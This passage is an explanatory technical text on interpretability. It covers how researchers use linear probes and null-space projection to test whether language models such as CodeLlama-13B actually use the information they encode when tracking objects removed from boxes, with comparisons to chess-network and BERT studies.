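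A probe trained on prompts with examples also failed on prompts without them. Tang and colleagues ran their box probes without examples, a setting in which Llama-3.1-70B often answers wrongly. Two worked examples greatly improve its answers, and in CodeLlama-13B they also change how a removal affects the objects in nearby boxes. Searching for a running record would therefore require new probes trained on prompts with examples. The model's higher accuracy on boxes does not by itself show that it has started to keep such a record, because on the grid, better answers did not require a more readable layout.

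## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

The three-way probe can detect a removal at both the object token and the box token, but this does not show that either signal affects the model's answer. Tang and colleagues therefore erased the signal at one token at a time and let the model complete the text. If the model leaves the jar out of its answer because of the signal, erasing the signal should make the model include the jar.

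### Erasing a direction

The method, null-space projection, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who developed it to remove information such as gender from word vectors. The null space of a probe's weight table W is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. These vectors give every label a score of zero before the probe adds its constants. The projection replaces an activation h with the closest vector in the null space. For a single row of weights w, the formula is

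Ph = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

In the two-number example from the first section, the weights were (1, 0) for "in" and (−1, 1) for "not in". The prediction depends only on their difference, w = (2, −1), so the projection needs to remove only that direction.

| | Activation read as "in" | Activation read as "not in" |
|---|---|---|
| h | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| w · h | 3 | −3 |
| Part along w | (1.2, −0.6) | (−1.2, 0.6) |
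| Ph | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| w · Ph | 0 | 0 |

After the projection, the probe's prediction depends only on its constants, so it gives "in" a probability of 0.38 in both cases. The two vectors still differ, but only in directions the probe doesn't use. The model's answer should change if its later layers use the removed direction to decide whether to name the watch, and stay the same if they use something else.

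After one projection, a new classifier can often still recover the property from other directions. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train another classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy, so the method removes only what linear classifiers can find.

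In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT needs to predict words. Removing any information might harm the model, so they compared each result with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Without erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

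| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasing the property | Word prediction after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59% expected from always giving the most common answer. But erasing this information, at least from the layer they edited, did not harm word prediction.

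### The removed object comes back

For each operation in the box task, Tang and colleagues chose 100 texts that contained only that operation and that the model had answered correctly. They projected the activation at one token of the operation phrase, in one layer, onto the null space of the probe's weights. For REMOVE, a fully successful edit would make the model name the removed object along with the others in the box. For PUT, it would make the model leave out the new object but still name the others.

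| Signal erased | At the object token | At the box token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tag | the removed object returns | the removed object stays out |
| Exist tag | the new object disappears, but often the others do too | the new object disappears and the others stay |

These effects occurred in early layers. For MOVE, leaving a box behaved like REMOVE and entering one behaved like PUT. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. In longer texts, erasing the remove tag at the object token in CodeLlama-13B's layer 3 worked about equally well wherever the phrase appeared.

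General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the jar's return. The three-way probe has three rows of weights, so projecting them all out removes at most three of 5,120 dimensions. Three random directions would typically contain only about 2% of a vector's length (√(3/5,120) ≈ 0.024).

A more plausible alternative is that the edit erased the object's name, since each classifier has to detect its own object as well as the removal. If the vector at "jar" no longer identified the jar, later layers might lack the information needed to leave it out. The jar would then return because its identity was lost, even if the information that it had been removed was intact. Erasing the directions of a probe trained only on objects' names would test this.

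### Why the exist tag works at the box token

The results for PUT fit a mechanism that Tang and colleagues had found by another method, path patching. They ran the model on a text with different objects, copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original run, and measured the change in the probability of the right object. This identified four groups of heads that work in sequence:

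1. In early layers, heads at the box number in the PUT phrase collect information about the phrase, including the object's position in the text.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question find the earlier mention of that number and copy the position.
3. Heads at the final "the" receive the position from the question's box number.
4. In later layers, other heads at "the" look up the object at that position and raise its score.

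At the box number in the PUT phrase, the first group of heads collects the object's position, so erasing the exist tag there should break the link between object and box. The model processes the opening description in a similar sequence, but mostly with different heads in the first two groups.

Erasing the exist tag at the object token is less precise. The model often stops naming both the new object and the box's original contents. In about 80% of these errors, it names an object next to the correct one in the text. In another 10%, it lists objects in the order they appeared, usually from the beginning. It usually still names the right number of objects, which suggests that it determines how many objects to list separately from which objects to list.

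### More attempts at the box token

Erasing a signal in one layer might fail because a later layer restores it. Tang and colleagues therefore erased the remove tag at the box token in all layers up to a chosen one, and then in all layers from a chosen one to the last. Neither erasure brought the removed object back.

They also tried to reverse the signal, using a method from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. It splits an activation into the part in the null space and the part along the probe's direction, then flips the second part if it is on the wrong side:

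new h = Ph − α(h − Ph).

The number α sets the strength, and α = 1 gives a mirror image of the original vector. In the example above, the activation (−1, 1) becomes (0.2, 0.4) + (1.2, −0.6) = (1.4, −0.2), and the probe's probability for "in" rises from 0.03 to 0.92. Tang and colleagues used this approach to push activations at the box token away from "removed" and, separately, to strengthen "exists", but neither change brought back the removed object.

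Ravfogel and colleagues had already found that probes can read information in layers where the model does not use it. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater", so a model has to recognise that "the officers love" is a separate clause. Probes could read the clause boundary in every layer of BERT, but only edits to this information in the middle layers changed the verb in the way expected from English grammar.

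Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in a vision model that counts shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from an image patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing it did change the answer, although the probe was much less accurate. They suggest that the model's attention had stopped reading from these patches by the last layers. The remove tag at the box token may likewise be readable without any later token retrieving it. (The previous character's traits in the multi-slot experiments were also readable at tokens that had almost no effect on simple questions.)

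Alternatively, the model may use the remove tag at both tokens, with either tag enough to keep the jar out of the answer. Erasing the tag at "2" would then not change the answer, because the tag at "jar" would remain. Erasing the tag at "jar" in an early layer could weaken both, because "2" comes later and can receive information from "jar". To test this, a researcher could erase the tag at "jar" and check whether the probe at "2" still detects a removal. If it does and the jar still reappears in the answer, the tag at "2" is not enough to keep it out.

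### Removal from the world instead of the box

Tang and colleagues conclude that REMOVE acts globally. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", "jar" comes before "Box 2", so a mark made at "jar" can record that the jar is gone, but not which box it was removed from. If this is the mark that affects the answer, the model should be less likely to name the jar whichever box the question is about.

This shortcut gives the right answer in the original texts because each object is in only one box at a time, every removal is valid, and PUT always introduces a new object. After its removal, the jar never belongs in a later answer.

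Tang and colleagues found earlier evidence of global removal by comparing objects' logits and ranks with and without a REMOVE phrase. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token's rank is its place in the list from highest score to lowest, so a larger number means a less likely token. They used 500 texts in which the phrase removed an object from the queried box and 500 in which it removed one from another box.

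In CodeLlama-13B, adding a REMOVE phrase raised the logits of most objects in the text. The researchers think the phrase makes the model more likely to predict objects that have already appeared. The removed object's logit rose less than the others, so the object moved down the ranking. When the object was removed from the queried box, its average gain was close to zero. Removing it from a different box also lowered its ranking, but by less.

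Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed the same order, with the largest drop for removals from the queried box. That larger drop suggests that some box-specific information also reaches the answer, though Tang and colleagues think it is too weak to override the global effect. Removals from other boxes also had an effect in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which they describe as models without code pretraining, so training on code is probably not the cause.

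When CodeLlama-13B had no examples in its prompt, removals from boxes near the queried one had more effect than removals from distant boxes. With two examples, this difference largely disappeared. The ranking comparison cannot settle the question by itself, because an object removed from another box doesn't belong in the queried box either. A stronger test needs texts in which global removal gives the wrong answer.

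### Three texts that global removal gets wrong

Tang and colleagues designed three kinds of text and generated 300 examples of each:

- **Removing an object from a box it is not in.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0". The hat should still be in Box 3.
- **The same object in two boxes.** Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain one.
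- **Putting a removed object back.** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

An error here means the model left out an object that was still in the queried box. For the texts with errors, the researchers erased the remove tag at the object token of the REMOVE phrase and counted how many answers now included the object. The repair rates in the table are for the single layer that worked best.

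| Text | CodeLlama-13B: errors | CodeLlama-13B: share repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | Llama-3.1-70B: share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not in the named box | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Same object in two boxes | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Removed object put back | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The model's behavior on the first kind of text may be reasonable, because a reader told to remove the hat from Box 0 might assume that the speaker had confused the boxes and wanted the hat gone. The text with two pills is less ambiguous, because the instruction is valid and affects only one of them. The larger model still left out the other pill 27% of the time.

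The error rates alone would be weak evidence for CodeLlama-13B, which often gives incomplete lists even on ordinary texts. But erasing the remove tag restored the object in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the errors on the first two kinds of text, so most of those omissions depended on the signal at the object token.

This edit could not serve as a general fix, because on an ordinary removal it brings back an object that should stay out. Whoever applies it must already know which removals the model should ignore or limit to one box.

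Errors were harder to repair in CodeLlama-13B when a removed object was put back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to put the operations in the right order, which erasing a tag cannot help with. This may not be the whole explanation, since without the removal, the latest statement about the peach still puts it in Box 0. A second mention of the object does not by itself prevent repair, because the text with two pills also has one. However, both pills appear before the REMOVE phrase, whereas the peach is put back after it. The vector at the later "peach" may already contain information about the removal before the edited layer, and editing the earlier "peach" would not undo that.

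Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this error, so a later PUT must be able to override its remove tag. The model's repair rate of 0.50 means little, because an error rate of 0.01 on 300 texts is only two to four errors.

### The missing part of the mechanism

These experiments identify a signal that affects the answer, but they don't show how. For PUT, Tang and colleagues traced the object's position through four groups of attention heads. They looked for a similar route for REMOVE by copying activations from a text in which the phrase removed an object at a different position. If the removed object's position was passed to the final token, the copied activations should have made the model leave out a different object.

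The researchers tried copying the object token, the box token, the full stop and the whole phrase. Even copying the whole phrase produced the expected answer only about 15% of the time, and the effect was strongest near layer 13. So some positional information may reach the answer, but it is not the main signal. They did not find a full circuit for REMOVE, so it is still unknown which heads read the tag and how they lower the object's score relative to the others.

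The strength of the suppression also probably does not explain most mistakes on ordinary removals. In CodeLlama-13B, the removed object's logit changed by about the same amount whether the model's first word was right or wrong, and its rank differed only slightly.

### Removing chess pieces along probe directions

Probe-based edits work better in a chess network, as they did in Othello-GPT. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million games and fitted a linear probe to identify the piece on each square. They then subtracted from the network's activations the probe's direction for the piece it was about to move, on that piece's square. If the edit worked, the network should choose a move that would be legal without the piece.

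Each edit was scored by the total probability that the network then gave to legal moves on the altered board. Edits made with linear probes averaged about 88%. Edits made with directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, averaged only 41%.

Neither figure is the share of edits that succeeded. An unedited network already gives 41.0% of its probability to moves that remain legal without the piece, since most positions allow several good moves. The sparse-autoencoder edits therefore achieved almost nothing. The linear edits closed about 81% of the gap between 41% and a perfect score:

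(88.8 − 41.0) / (100 − 41.0) ≈ 0.81.

Random vectors of the same length left the network's top prediction unchanged 98.75% of the time. The linear edits must therefore work because of their direction and not only their size.

The best layers for probing and for editing again differed, with probe accuracy peaking at layers 7 and 8 and edits working best from layers 3 to 7. Davis and colleagues suggest that earlier edits come before the network has computed the relevant information, and later edits come after the network has used it. The choice of token may matter in the same way. They edited the token at which the network was choosing a move, where it uses the board state immediately. In the box task, the remove tag is in the middle of the text, and the network has to retrieve it at a later token.

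### What an intervention can and cannot prove

A successful edit proves that the model uses something in the changed part of the activation. But that part may not represent exactly the state named by the probe's label, as the Othello edits with colour labels showed. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested this with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

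Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. A probe's direction can therefore mix signals that the model uses with others that have little effect on its answers. Of the 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true. The features affected which word the model chose, but removing them did not make its answers more honest.

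An edit should also be complete, fully changing the intended property, and selective, leaving other properties alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited whether BERT represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, and measured completeness and selectivity with separate probes in the final layer. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

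| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Reverse the property | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The two edits used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because it creates an activation that no real sentence would produce. An English subject, for example, is always either singular or plural. Similarly, a phrase about the jar either puts it somewhere or takes it away, so an activation with neither signal may be unlike anything the model has processed. The reversals at the box token also failed, so erasure alone does not explain the null result. However, linear reversal was less reliable than non-linear methods in most of BERT's earlier layers, and the remove tag is also strongest early in the network.

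An edit can also fail because the probe has found a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the weight on each component is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Here cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose a component that the model uses has variance 4 and covariance 1, and another component has variance 0.0001 and, by chance, covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

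Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses what a probe for a person's year of birth reads. They took the activation for one person, replaced its value along the probe's direction with another person's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. When the probe was trained without a penalty, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. With a penalty chosen for its effect on the edits, the error fell to 7.1. A direction trained directly to change the answer did slightly better, at 6.4. The probe without a penalty fitted its training data best, even though editing along its direction had no effect.

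The three-way probe also had no penalty and few examples of each removal, so its direction at the box token could have a similar problem. The regression result does not apply directly, because the three-way probe is a classifier and its short training may have limited the size of its weights. It is also somewhat reassuring that edits to the exist tag worked at the same box token, with probes trained in the same way. But "removed" had only about half as many examples per pair as "exists", so the direction for removals may still be worse.

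*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends erasing more directions after a failure, but it also describes a model in which removing 16 directions still had no selective effect. The information seemed to be mixed with signals that the model needed for other tasks. Erasing more directions may remove the information more completely, but it also makes other damage more likely.

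Copying a real activation from another text, as in the beaker experiment, doesn't require finding a direction, but it also copies everything else encoded at that token. Davis and colleagues tried a related edit in the chess network, adding to an activation a scaled copy of the activation from six tokens later in the same game. After the edit, only 55% of the network's probability went to choices that were legal on the original board, and 62% to choices that were legal on the later board. Although the added vector came from a real position, it disrupted the network's predictions more than it shifted them toward the later position.
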